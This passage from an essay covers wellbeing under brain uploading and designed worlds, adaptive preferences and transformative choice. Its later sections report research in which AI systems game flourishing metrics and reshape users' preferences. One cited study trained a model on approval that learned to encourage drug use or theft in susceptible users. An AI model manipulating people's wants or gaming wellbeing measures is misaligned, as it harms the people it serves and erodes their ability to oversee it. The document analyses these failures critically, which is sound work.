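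The first human uploads would probably have faults of this kind. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* predicts that researchers will build models, test them, fail and try again for years. With a human brain, some of the failed models might be confused or in pain. In 2014, Anders Sandberg, who helped write the first roadmap for brain emulation, proposed that developers assume an emulation has the same mental capacities as the original and treat it accordingly. This would slow research but reduce the risk of hurting minds that cannot show what is wrong.

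### Depending on whoever runs the computer

An upload would need someone to supply electricity, repair the hardware and keep out intruders. Its owner could pause, move or sell it, and a bankruptcy could end its life. Marta already depends on farmers and doctors, but they don't have that kind of control over her.

Scientists could use an accurate upload for experiments that would be impossible on a living animal. This would be very useful with a fly but dangerous for Marta. A stranger could run a stolen copy of her in a simulated cell, where she would have less control over her surroundings than any prisoner in solitary confinement. She might also be unable to die, because an upload could end its life only if the operator allowed it. Having that option mattered a lot in the earlier example of permanent boredom.

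The economist Robin Hanson argued in *The Age of Em* (2016) that companies could copy their best workers cheaply, so competition would push an upload's wages down to about the cost of running it. Marta would then have to keep working to stay switched on. This prediction assumes a market with few restrictions on copying, and governments could add more.

Operators could also edit Marta. They might remove a phobia or chronic pain, which could do her more good than any treatment available now. But they could also make her fond of her employer or content with an empty room. After an edit like that, a rating of 9 out of 10 would mainly show what the operator wanted her to feel. She could ask for a rule against changes she had not agreed to, but someone outside the computer would have to enforce it.

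### Living at another speed

A computer could run a mind faster or slower than a brain does. The first human emulations might be slow, since even simplified models of mammal brains are hard to run in real time. Later ones might be fast. The table shows what three speeds would mean for Marta if she called her sister for an hour every week.

| Speed compared with a brain | How long 300 calendar years would feel | Felt time between the starts of calls | How long an hour's call would feel |
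|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 30 years | 17 hours | 6 minutes |
| The same | 300 years | 7 days | 1 hour |
| Ten times | 3,000 years | 70 days | 10 hours |

If Marta ran at ten times normal speed, each of her sister's replies on a call would seem to take many seconds. She could slow down for the call, but between calls she would still live through ten times as much time as her sister. If she ran at one-tenth speed, she would experience only a few years before her sister grew old and died. Marta would probably make most of her friends among uploads running at her speed.

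A faster mind also reaches any limit sooner. If boredom set in after 250 years of experience, a mind running at ten times normal speed would be bored after 25 calendar years. Anyone who promises Marta 300 years should therefore specify whether they mean calendar years or years she would experience.

### Backups and copies

Some transhumanists hope that backups would remove most causes of death. Suppose Marta, an uploaded mind, makes a backup on 1 January, and a fire destroys the computer she runs on on 1 July. Engineers start the backup, which remembers nothing after 1 January. If continuity is what matters, Marta has survived but lost six months of memories, as she might after a head injury. If each running mind is a separate person, the Marta who was running when the fire started has died, and a very similar person has replaced her.

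Two copies of a woman's mind running at the same time would share one sister, one house and one set of savings. Both would remember buying the house, so neither would think of herself as the newcomer. They would become less alike if, for example, one moved to Japan and the other stayed at home.

Extra copies would not necessarily make Marta's own life better. If two copies each lived for 100 years at 7 out of 10, their yearly scores would total 1,400, but each copy's own life would account for only 700. Someone who wants to add as much happiness to the world as possible might welcome the second copy, but Marta has less reason to because she is asking how well her own life would go.

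An operator might also start a copy in the morning to answer letters and delete it at five o'clock. Parfit might say that little is lost, because another Marta continues with everything but that day's memories. A hedonist would count the day as good if it was pleasant, but would count any later pleasure the copy missed as a loss. A desire theorist would point out that the copy woke up wanting to see her sister at Christmas. Marta might have agreed to the arrangement the night before, and the copy would remember agreeing but might feel differently by the afternoon.

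## Judging a change that alters the person who judges it

Each of Marta's three offers could change what she cares about, so she may judge the result by different values from those she held when she accepted. People tend to rate a changed life as worse than those living it do. For example, most people say they would refuse to enter the experience machine, but about half of De Brigard's students said they would stay if they learned they were already in one.

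People who have undergone such a change may no longer notice what their new life lacks, but those who haven't are judging a life they have never lived, so each group has a reason to distrust the other's judgment.

### What healthy people expect of dialysis

Haemodialysis can keep people with kidney failure alive by using a machine to filter their blood, usually three times a week for about three hours. In a 1978 study, patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. Either group could have been wrong. The patients might have been hiding their unhappiness from their carers, or remembering a few good moments better than many dull ones.

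Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, avoided this problem by recording moods as they happened. They matched 49 American dialysis patients with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and similar age and education. For a week, all participants carried a handheld computer that beeped at random, about once every 90 minutes. They rated their mood just before the beep from −2 ("very unpleasant") to 2 ("very pleasant"). Participants also estimated how they would feel in other circumstances.

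| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Remembered at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | (patients only) |

Healthy people expected life on dialysis to be unpleasant on average, but patients' lives were pleasant on average. The recorded difference in mood between patients and healthy people was 0.13 points, which could be due to chance. Dialysis may still lower mood a little, since the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 points or more. Healthy people, however, predicted a drop of more than a full point.

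The patients also overestimated how good they would have felt if they had never been ill. They thought they would have averaged 1.16, well above what healthy people actually felt. Riis and colleagues suggest that the patients were imagining the joy of recovering, which would wear off, rather than the ordinary days of someone who had always been well.

Only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part, but the volunteers do not seem to have been unusually cheerful, since those who refused but filled in a short questionnaire put their average mood at 0.74. Rescaling is harder to rule out. The researchers doubt that it explains the result because, in their other work, the gap between patients and healthy people was larger when the points on the scale were clearly defined.

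The main reason outsiders get it so wrong seems to be that they don't foresee how far people adapt. They may also think only about what would change, such as the needles and the diet, and forget what would stay the same, such as the television and the grandchildren, although the evidence for this explanation is weaker. People underestimate adaptation to good changes too, so Marta should distrust her excitement about the designed world as well as her dread of losing her body.

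The study measured mood, but a healthy person might fear illness because of what it would do to their work or sense of identity. The large household panels found that disability lowered life satisfaction for years. Outsiders may therefore often be right that a change would do harm but wrong about how much.

### Adaptive preferences

Insiders' reports raise the opposite worry, that people are content because they have stopped wanting what they cannot have. An adaptive preference is one a person forms by fitting her wants to her options. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book on the subject *Sour Grapes*, after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished the fox's change of mind, which happens without his realising it, from deliberately training oneself to want less.

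The economist Amartya Sen thought that adaptation could hide severe deprivation. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, although widows were generally more deprived. Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry part of southern India who had no reliable clean water and did not complain about it. After they learned about their situation through a government programme, they began demanding better services. Sen and Nussbaum concluded that a society should look at what people are able to do and be, as well as how satisfied they are.

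The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, objects to explaining the contentment of disabled people in the same way. She argues that we can dismiss their contentment as a distortion only if we already know that disability makes life worse, which is the point in dispute. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, quotes her comparison with the 1950s, when most people thought it was common sense that being gay was less good than being straight. Anyone who believed this could have dismissed any gay person's happiness as making the best of a bad situation.

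Barnes defends a "mere-difference" view, on which being disabled makes someone different but does not by itself make them worse off. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu object that she cannot explain why it is wrong to cause a disability. Barnes responds in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* that they have misunderstood the view. She had already argued that it can be wrong to interfere with someone, and that adjusting to a change can be hard, even if neither the old life nor the new one is better. Marta's first years as an upload could similarly be miserable even if the life she settled into was as good as her old one.

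Barnes is right that contentment alone is not evidence of distortion, but her comparison doesn't show that disability is harmless, since common sense is sometimes correct. The dialysis patients help show what undistorted contentment might look like. They rated their own health much lower than healthy people rated theirs, unlike the widows, and they overestimated how good it would be to be healthy, whereas the fox belittled the grapes he couldn't reach.

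According to Jessica Begon, people who call a preference adaptive may mean that it is a poor guide either to what is good for the person or to what others owe her. A wheelchair user who has lost interest in the upstairs rooms of her library may be rational and have a good life, but the library should still install a lift.

### Four questions about contentment

Four questions can help tell healthy adaptation from distortion. Does the person know what other lives are like? Could she live differently, and if not, would she keep her preference if she could? Did someone who benefits from her contentment produce it? Does her contentment last when she learns more or her circumstances change?

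Suppose Tom lost the use of his legs in a motorcycle crash 15 years ago and says his life is good. Suppose also that Marta has lived for ten years in a designed world that is badly run, and says she loves her single small room.

| | Tom | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Remembers walking and has friends who walk | Engineers have blocked news from outside |
| Alternatives | Cannot walk, but chose his home, job and friends | Could have a bigger home, but nobody has told her |
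| Manipulation | None, since most people expected him to be unhappy | Engineers altered her brain to save space |
| Stability | Has lasted through a divorce and a new career | Lasts while the alteration does |

We should believe Tom's report but not Marta's. His weakest answer is about alternatives, because he has no way to walk again. But people cannot change their height or age either, and we do not distrust everyone who has come to terms with being short or seventy. A lack of alternatives should worry us mainly when the person also lacks information or when someone is withholding the alternatives.

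Stability alone is the least reliable sign, because an alteration to the brain might outlast any ordinary mood. The important test is whether contentment survives a real challenge, and the silence of the women in southern India did not survive one. The engineers could switch off Marta's alteration, let her spend a month outside and then ask her again.

We should ask the same questions about outsiders' judgements. A healthy person's dread of dialysis is poorly informed, and it probably would not last if they had to live with the treatment. Tom's good answers show that his contentment is an informed judgement of his own, but they don't prove that his life is good, since an objective list theorist could still think he has lost something important.

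### Experiences that nobody can imagine beforehand

Information is the hardest of the four to get before a radical change. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already done so and love their new lives, but they say a human could not understand what it is like. Their enthusiasm is hard to use as evidence because they now have the preferences of vampires.

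Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, defines a transformative experience as one that changes a person in two ways. It teaches her what something is like, which she could not have learned without going through it, and it changes what she cares about most. A first taste of durian, a pungent fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, usually does only the first. Having a first child can do both, as can an implant that gives hearing to someone who has always been deaf. Paul's argument runs roughly as follows:

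1. People usually make big personal choices by imagining what each future would be like for them and picking the one they value most.
2. Nobody can know what a transformative experience is like before having it.
3. They therefore cannot tell how much they would value it.
4. Even if they could, the experience may change their values, and it is unclear whether the old or the new values should decide.
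5. They therefore cannot make such a choice rationally in the usual way.

The conclusion applies only to choices that depend on what the experience would be like. Someone whose present life is unbearable may have good reason to change it without knowing what comes next.

Many philosophers reject step 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling already knows something about being a parent. Amy Kind thinks that imagining an unfamiliar experience is difficult but possible, and that some people are better at it than others. These replies help less with gaining a new sense, and even less with uploading, because Marta has never had an experience much like living without a body.

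Others reject step 3. Suppose everyone who looks into a mystery box enjoys it, but nobody can describe what they saw. It would be reasonable to look. Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, applies the same idea to parenthood with invented figures. If 30% of parents value being a parent at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10, the expected value for someone with no other evidence is:

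(0.3 × −12) + (0.6 × 3) + (0.1 × 10) = −0.8

Someone deciding whether to have a child can use statistics about other people to estimate how much she would value being a parent, and compare that with the value of staying childless, even though she can't imagine being a parent. Paul objects that such a choice is inauthentic because it replaces her own point of view with statistics about other people. Pettigrew replies that other people's experiences are evidence about what the chooser herself would value. This seems right, since someone who asks friends whether a film is worth seeing is still choosing for herself.

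Sarah Moss raises the more practical difficulty that the figures may not apply to a person who differs from those who supplied them. This would be a serious problem for the first uploads. Marta would have no earlier uploads to ask, and the first volunteers might be mostly people who were already dying. Even later, an upload's account could not prove that it felt anything.

Paul advises choosing according to whether one wants to discover who one will become. Pettigrew objects that this ignores everything else the person cares about. Paul's advice also gives little help to someone like Marta, who is choosing between two unfamiliar lives. Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommended smaller, reversible steps, such as living together before marrying. Marta could try the designed world for a year, but she could not undo a destructive upload.

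### Weighing past, present and future selves

Step 4 remains even if Marta knows exactly how she will change. Pettigrew treats her choice like a decision on behalf of a group, whose members are Marta at different times. The value of an option is a weighted average:

V = (w₁ × past value) + (w₂ × present value) + (w₃ × future value)

The three weights add up to 1. Suppose Marta values life in the designed world at 3 now, but would value it at 9 after living there. She values staying at home at 5 and always would. Leaving her past self out for the moment gives these results:

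| Weight on present self | Weight on future self | Designed world | Home | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 | Home |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 5 | Designed world |
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 5 | Designed world |

She should move if her future self gets more than a third of the weight. The facts about both lives are the same in every row, so two people could agree on those facts and still give her opposite advice because they give her future self different weights.

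The calculation requires the 3 and the 9 to be in the same units. If a point on Marta's later scale were worth only half as much, the 9 would equal 4.5 and she should stay at home whatever the weights. Paul doubts that we can make such comparisons reliably, and also objects that the method treats Marta's future self as if she were somebody else.

Pettigrew thinks rationality leaves people a lot of freedom in deciding how much weight to give each of their selves, but suggests giving more to the selves they are more closely connected to. Two selves can be connected by shared memories and beliefs, or by similar values. A past self can also have made sacrifices that benefit the present one. If Marta spent her thirties saving for a house by the sea, she has some reason to count what she wanted then, even if she now prefers the city. Richard Brandt and many other philosophers would give past wishes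 no weight.

Putting all the weight on Marta's present view would leave the decision to someone who may badly mispredict the life she is judging. But counting every year equally would give that view little influence, because her 300 future years would get five-sixths of the weight and her first sixty only one-sixth. If she valued the designed world at 3 throughout her first sixty years and at 9 from then on, it would score 8.

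### Why later approval is not enough

If we counted only the future self's judgment, the best choice would be whichever one produced the most approval. Suppose a drug would make Marta value life in an empty room at 10, though she now values it at 0. The empty room would then rank above both her home and the designed world, even though the room had not improved. A cult leader could defend any conversion the same way, as long as it made the convert grateful enough.

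Later approval also gives no reason to prefer one change over another when the person would approve of either afterward. Pettigrew imagines Deborah, who has a temporary virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months, there is no such risk. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and be glad of her choice. Her future gladness therefore cannot justify becoming pregnant now.

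Policymakers face a version of this problem when they try to make people better off by those people's own standards. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein 2025) argues that this standard may give no single answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy either way. Pettigrew notes that someone nudged into such a choice may approve of the nudge only because it changed her values.

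Equal weights reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose Marta's past, present and future selves all value life in an unjust society at 2, and campaigning would raise this to 4 for all three. Learning to love the injustice would leave her past and present selves' values at 2 but raise her future self's to 9. With equal weights, campaigning scores 4 and learning to love the injustice scores 4.3. Pettigrew finds such conclusions monstrous, which is one reason to give less weight to selves whose values are far from one's present ones. If Marta's future self had a weight of only 0.2, learning to love the injustice would score 3.4, less than campaigning.

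Even this protection can fail if the change is gradual. Engineers might alter Marta slightly every year, so that each year's Marta was close to the next year's and gave that later self nearly full weight. After a century she might love the empty room, having approved every step towards a life she would have refused at the start. To prevent this, she would have to judge the whole series of changes before the first one was made.

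She could also ask someone else to hold her to that judgement. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit land and signs a document giving it to the peasants. Only his wife can cancel the document, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later loses his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thought the wife should keep her promise, because the older man cannot release her from what she owes the younger one.

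Marta might similarly ask her sister to bring her home from the designed world after a year, whatever Marta said by then. But if Marta had simply adapted, her sister would be making a happy woman leave because of a bad prediction. Her sister would be wiser to promise to bring her home only if someone had tampered with her wants or kept information from her, and otherwise to trust what Marta said.

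## What an AI told to promote human flourishing would have to decide

While Marta's sister would have to judge only one person's contentment, an AI told to promote human flourishing might have to judge everyone's. It might also run the medicine, computers and surroundings that their contentment depended on. Flourishing is wellbeing in a broad sense that includes health, meaning, character and relationships as well as happiness. To make an AI increase flourishing, engineers have to choose something the AI can measure, and the simplest measures can all rise while people's lives get worse.

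### Why simple targets fail

A flawed measure does little damage when people use it only to compare ordinary policies. A government that wants higher life satisfaction will probably look at unemployment and mental health care. A powerful AI could search far more options, including some no government would consider, and choose whichever raised the number most easily. This would be an extreme case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

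Suppose the target is reported life satisfaction, and Marta reports 7. An AI running the designed world could keep her from learning how good life can be, until the top of her scale had shrunk from 10 units to 6. If her actual satisfaction then fell from 7 units to 5.4, her reported score would rise to 5.4 / 0.6 = 9. The AI could also raise the average score by neglecting the unhappiest people until they died, because their low scores would no longer be counted.

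An AI told to maximize pleasure would not have to rely on a rating scale, but it would have no reason to promote friendship or music if an electrode produced more pleasure with fewer resources. If it judged pleasure by how eagerly people returned to the device, it would also mistake wanting for liking. Better brain measurements could correct that mistake, but the AI would still have no reason to promote friendship or music, a result that a convinced hedonist would accept.

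Satisfying preferences sounds more respectful because Marta's own wants would set the target, but the AI could change those wants. Making her want a small room may be easier than building her a large one.

### When an AI can change the preferences it serves

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out this problem mathematically. Developers usually train an AI to maximise a reward function, a formula that scores its actions, and assume that the person's preferences behind the formula never change. The paper drops that assumption. It uses θ for a person's state of mind and R_θ for the scores someone in that state would give. The AI's actions can change θ, so its total score depends on which θ is used to calculate it.

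In one paper's main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He would score the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he would then score each later exposure at +100. Over ten steps, the total would be −100 + (9 × 100) = 800. An AI that maximises the scores Bob gives at the time will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. If it uses only his original scores, it will leave him alone. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when they met, the same rule would make the AI keep him one, and pull him back if he began to have doubts.

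Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives.

| Whose judgement the AI uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in early mistakes |
| The views the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve those views |
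| The person's at each moment, with no influence on their views allowed | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| The person's now, ignoring the future | Allows quick tricks such as clickbait |
| One view chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every view the person could come to hold, none of which may prefer inaction | May allow only inaction |

An AI that uses a fixed judgement may still interfere with the person's wants. In an example adapted from Parfit, a man, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that counted only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Marta could suffer in the same way if an AI held her to the enthusiasm she felt at sixty for the designed world.

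The last objective in the table is the most cautious. It would let an AI cure Marta's arthritis, assuming every version of her would welcome the cure. But it gives a veto to every self she could become, including ones that only manipulation could produce. For example, if engineers could make her love an empty room, that possible version of her could prevent the AI from giving her furniture now.

The formulas also can't be used to distinguish good influence from bad. Bob's numbers could equally describe a man who dreads exercise until he starts and then loves it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that somebody has to make a moral judgement about which influences are acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends through big changes without a theory of whose preferences count.

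These examples are invented, so they show that an objective can fail but not how often it would. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to win approval from simulated users. Some users asked the model, acting as a therapist, about their urge to take drugs or steal, and approved when it encouraged them. The model soon learned to do so. When only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to recognise them from clues about their character and gave everyone else sensible advice. Extra safety training helped little, and removing bad conversations from the training data sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulated users were language models instructed how to react, so real people might respond differently.

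Records of real use partly support the worry. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more approval than average. Some people sent personal messages that the AI had written for them and later regretted it, and one said "it wasn't me". The study mostly measured potential harm, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. Even so, it suggests that approval at the time is a poor sign that an influence is good.

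Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should stop treating preferences as fixed and govern how AI changes them. They want people's values to develop coherently, from accurate beliefs and without manipulation, in ways people endorse on reflection. This standard would rule out secretly teaching Marta to love a small room. It helps less if the designed world changes her openly over a century, because by the time she reflects on the change, she will already have undergone it.

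### Fun theory and extrapolated volition

Another approach is to describe a good future in more detail before asking a machine to produce it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Fun Theory*, asks how much fun the universe could hold and whether people would ever run out of it. A wiki entry also called *Fun Theory* lists beauty, pleasure, love, company, learning and challenge among the things people need for a fulfilled life, so an AI that maximised only one would neglect the rest.

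Yudkowsky's summary, *31 Laws of Fun*, advises anyone imagining a utopia to picture a typical day for someone who has been adapting to it for a while. A tired peasant would be delighted to hear that he would never have to work again, but might not be enjoying himself two months later. The advice fits the evidence on adaptation, and Marta could apply it by picturing an ordinary Tuesday in her fortieth year in the designed world. But she might misjudge what that day would be like, as healthy people did when they imagined life on dialysis.

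The title of Alicorn's (2012) reply, *Local Ordinances of Fun*, hints at the objection that rules about fun may hold only for some people. Someone who dislikes challenges could be miserable in a world built to supply them.

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a way to avoid writing the list in advance. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and act on that. Manipulating Marta would then gain the AI nothing, because it would be acting on what she would want if she were better informed, not on wishes it had planted.

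Carroll and colleagues group this proposal with objectives that rely on one view chosen as correct. Somebody would have to decide which improvements to Marta's thinking count, and acting on her idealised wishes might still mean pushing the actual Marta into a life she hated. There may also be no single set of idealised wishes. If Marta spent a century studying Parfit, she might come to favour uploading, while a century of gardening might leave her firmly against it. Both would be Marta after longer thought, and that much thinking could itself change what she values.

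### Letting users and institutions define flourishing

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, also doubt that human flourishing has one coherent endpoint. They include researchers from universities and several leading AI companies. They want AI to actively support flourishing as well as avoid harm, with users and communities deciding what flourishing means. They compare such an AI to a doctor who knows more than the patient but lets the patient make the final choice. Marta could authorise an AI to favour her long-term goals over passing impulses, for instance by reminding her to call her sister when she would rather play a game.

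They also want many institutions to share control over the values built into AI. Citizens' assemblies could help write the principles, independent auditors could check whether systems followed them, and communities could add their own values to a general model. A group that disagreed could "fork and exit", meaning it could copy the shared values, change them and leave.

This suits a designed world better than an upload. Marta could move to a world with rules she liked, but an upload could not leave a computer whose owner refused to transfer it. Children would have less choice than either. In one of the proposal's examples, a parent buys a set of values for an AI that will help with homeschooling. In a designed world, a parent's purchase might shape everything the child saw.

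Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when an AI may resist people's stated wishes for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and who should be held responsible if the AI is wrong. They also accept that their approach favours liberty and pluralism, which some traditions rank below stability or authority.

### What current tests measure

The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, scores AI models' answers to 1,229 questions about character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. More than three-quarters of the questions have a fixed correct answer, and many of these come from existing tests of subjects such as anatomy and philosophy. The rest ask for advice on everyday matters such as retirement savings, and other AI models, acting as experts, grade the replies.

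None of the 28 models reached the target of 90 out of 100. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 72 overall, including 88 for finances and 43 for faith. The benchmark combines the seven scores with a geometric mean, the seventh root of their product, to keep a strength in one area from hiding a weakness in another. A score near zero would pull the total down sharply, but even with a 43, o3's total was close to its ordinary average of 73.

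A good score shows that a model gives answers the judges like, but it is weak evidence that the model's users go on to live better. Laukkonen and colleagues criticise current tests for using single questions and answers. They want studies that follow people over time to check whether AI makes them more capable or just more dependent.

In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose using surveys and records such as sickness absence to measure effects on people directly, covering physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. Their "return on flourishing" is the change in flourishing divided by the resources spent. In an invented example, a company adopts AI and raises output by 15%, but its workers lose autonomy, security and meaning. The project would fail despite its profits, because Ruan and colleagues do not allow gains in one area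 to make up for serious losses in another.

Nobody has validated this framework in a trial, and Ruan and colleagues say it is not ready to serve as an AI's reward function. But one of their equations adds flourishing to an AI's objective and increases its weight as machines make goods abundant. A system that maximised this objective could find the same shortcuts as any other system.

Neither approach covers changes as large as Marta's. The benchmark grades advice about ordinary lives. Ruan and colleagues would compare people who had undergone a change with similar people who had not. That might work for a designed world, but not for uploads, because none exist. It is also unclear what physical wellbeing would mean for a mind without a body.

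### A calculation that favours uploading

Ruan and colleagues contrast their method with the WELLBY, a unit equal to one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. An AI that only added up WELLBYs would give Marta alarming advice.

Suppose she has 30 years left at level 7, a total of 210 units. A destructive upload might last 1,000 years at 7, for 7,000 units. Let p be the chance that it works, meaning that the upload is conscious, is Marta and lives that well. If it fails, she gets nothing. Uploading has the higher expected total when:

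7,000 × p > 210, or p > 0.03

The AI would recommend the upload at any chance of success above 3%, because the 7s cancel out and only the ratio of 30 years to 1,000 matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the upload is conscious, a 40% chance that a conscious upload is Marta, and a 50% chance that her life there goes well. Multiplying these gives a 6% chance of success, so the AI would recommend uploading even though she has a 94% chance of losing 30 good years. If the company promised 10,000 years instead, a 0.3% chance would be enough.

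The calculation depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate well. Engineers might test how often an upload behaves as Marta would, but no existing experiment shows how often it *is* Marta, and the result depends on whether that chance is 1% or 5%. The calculation also leaves out bad outcomes. Suppose a 5% chance of success adds 350 units to the expected total, but there is another 5% chance that Marta survives in misery, at −5 units a year for 1,000 years, with no way to end it. That would subtract 250 units and leave 100, fewer than if she stayed as she is.

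The calculation also compares uploading now with never uploading, but Marta could wait until she is 80. The table leaves out the chance of misery and assumes she lives that long.

| Choice | Chance of success | Expected units |
|---|---|---|
| Never upload | – | 210 |
| Upload now | 5% | 350 |
| Upload in 20 years, with no progress | 5% | 140 + 350 = 490 |
| Upload in 20 years, with much better technology | 50% | 140 + 3,500 = 3,640 |

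Even without any progress, waiting adds 20 good years. If a healthy woman of sixty had a one-in-five chance of dying halfway through the wait, the third row would still come to 406. An AI that considered every option would therefore tell her to wait. The case for uploading is much stronger for a patient with a month to live, who could not wait.

The answer is also the same whether or not Marta wants to be uploaded. An AI that cared only about the total would have a reason to upload her and everyone else in their sleep.

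Finally, the sum counts each extra year as much as the last. Marta may care less about distant future selves who share few of her memories and values. If each year counted 2% less than the one before, her 30 years would be worth about 159 units and the upload's 1,000 years about 350. She would then need a chance of about 45% instead of 3%. If she cares about the level of her wellbeing rather than its total, the upload offers no gain, because that level would still be 7.

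### Reversible steps, volunteers and exits

These gaps suggest rules that an AI, or the people in charge of it, could follow without settling which theory of wellbeing is true. The simplest is to prefer steps that people can undo. Marta could spend a month in the designed world, then a year, and keep her old home throughout. If her engineers had misjudged what she needed, she would lose a year rather than three centuries.

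Caution also does harm, because people die while trials run and ageing is itself irreversible. A destructive upload cannot be made reversible, and a long series of small steps can lead someone to an outcome she would have refused at the start. Reversibility is therefore a strong reason to try designed worlds before uploading, but a weak reason to deny an upload to a dying patient who has asked for one.

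Trials with volunteers would provide evidence that the calculation lacks. Researchers could offer places in a designed world to half of the applicants, chosen by lot, and follow both halves for years. For life extension, they could study the first extra decade before anyone committed to thirty extra years. Uploading is harder to test, because an uploaded volunteer's report of feeling cheerful would not prove that anyone felt that way, and failed early uploads might suffer. Volunteers also differ from other people, so a successful trial would justify offering the change more widely but not imposing it.

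A right to leave protects people whom the trials failed to represent. It also gives researchers evidence that does not depend on a rating scale, because they can see who walks out. But the McGill students could leave their cubicles and still had a bad time. The right also does little for people who have nowhere to go, so someone would have to maintain homes and jobs outside. An upload's only exit might be deletion, so an upload that asked to leave would need a waiting period with independent care to tell permanent misery from treatable depression.

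Even a right to leave would not protect someone if the AI had removed their wish to leave. Consent and the right to leave work as safeguards only if the AI may not change what people want in order to get their agreement, and if someone other than the AI checks that it hasn't.

### Who should make the decision

The case for letting an AI decide is that people often choose badly because they mispredict how they will feel, while an AI might have studied millions of lives. But others can learn from one person's bad choice, whereas if an AI made the same mistake for everyone, there might be nobody unaffected left to notice it. Present systems also give little reason to trust an AI with the choice, since training a model on people's approval can teach it to manipulate them.

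An AI that completes a task someone has given it is different from one that governs people's lives. This distinction is easy to apply to uploading, because Marta could make the decision herself and then have an AI scan her brain. It is harder to apply to the designed world, where an AI might choose the weather, the news and whom she sat next to at dinner. Each choice would be a small task, but together they would govern much of her life. Marta would need to be able to inspect and overrule these choices, and to switch the system off for a while to see whether she still liked living there.

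An AI that left the decision to people would also have to decide which people. Marta can reasonably decide about her own brain. But if most of her friends uploaded, staying behind would become lonelier, so their choices would affect hers. Voters could decide whether to keep towns and hospitals open for those who stay, since that is a matter for everyone. Children born in a designed world cannot consent beforehand, which is a reason to make sure they learn about life outside and can leave when they grow up.
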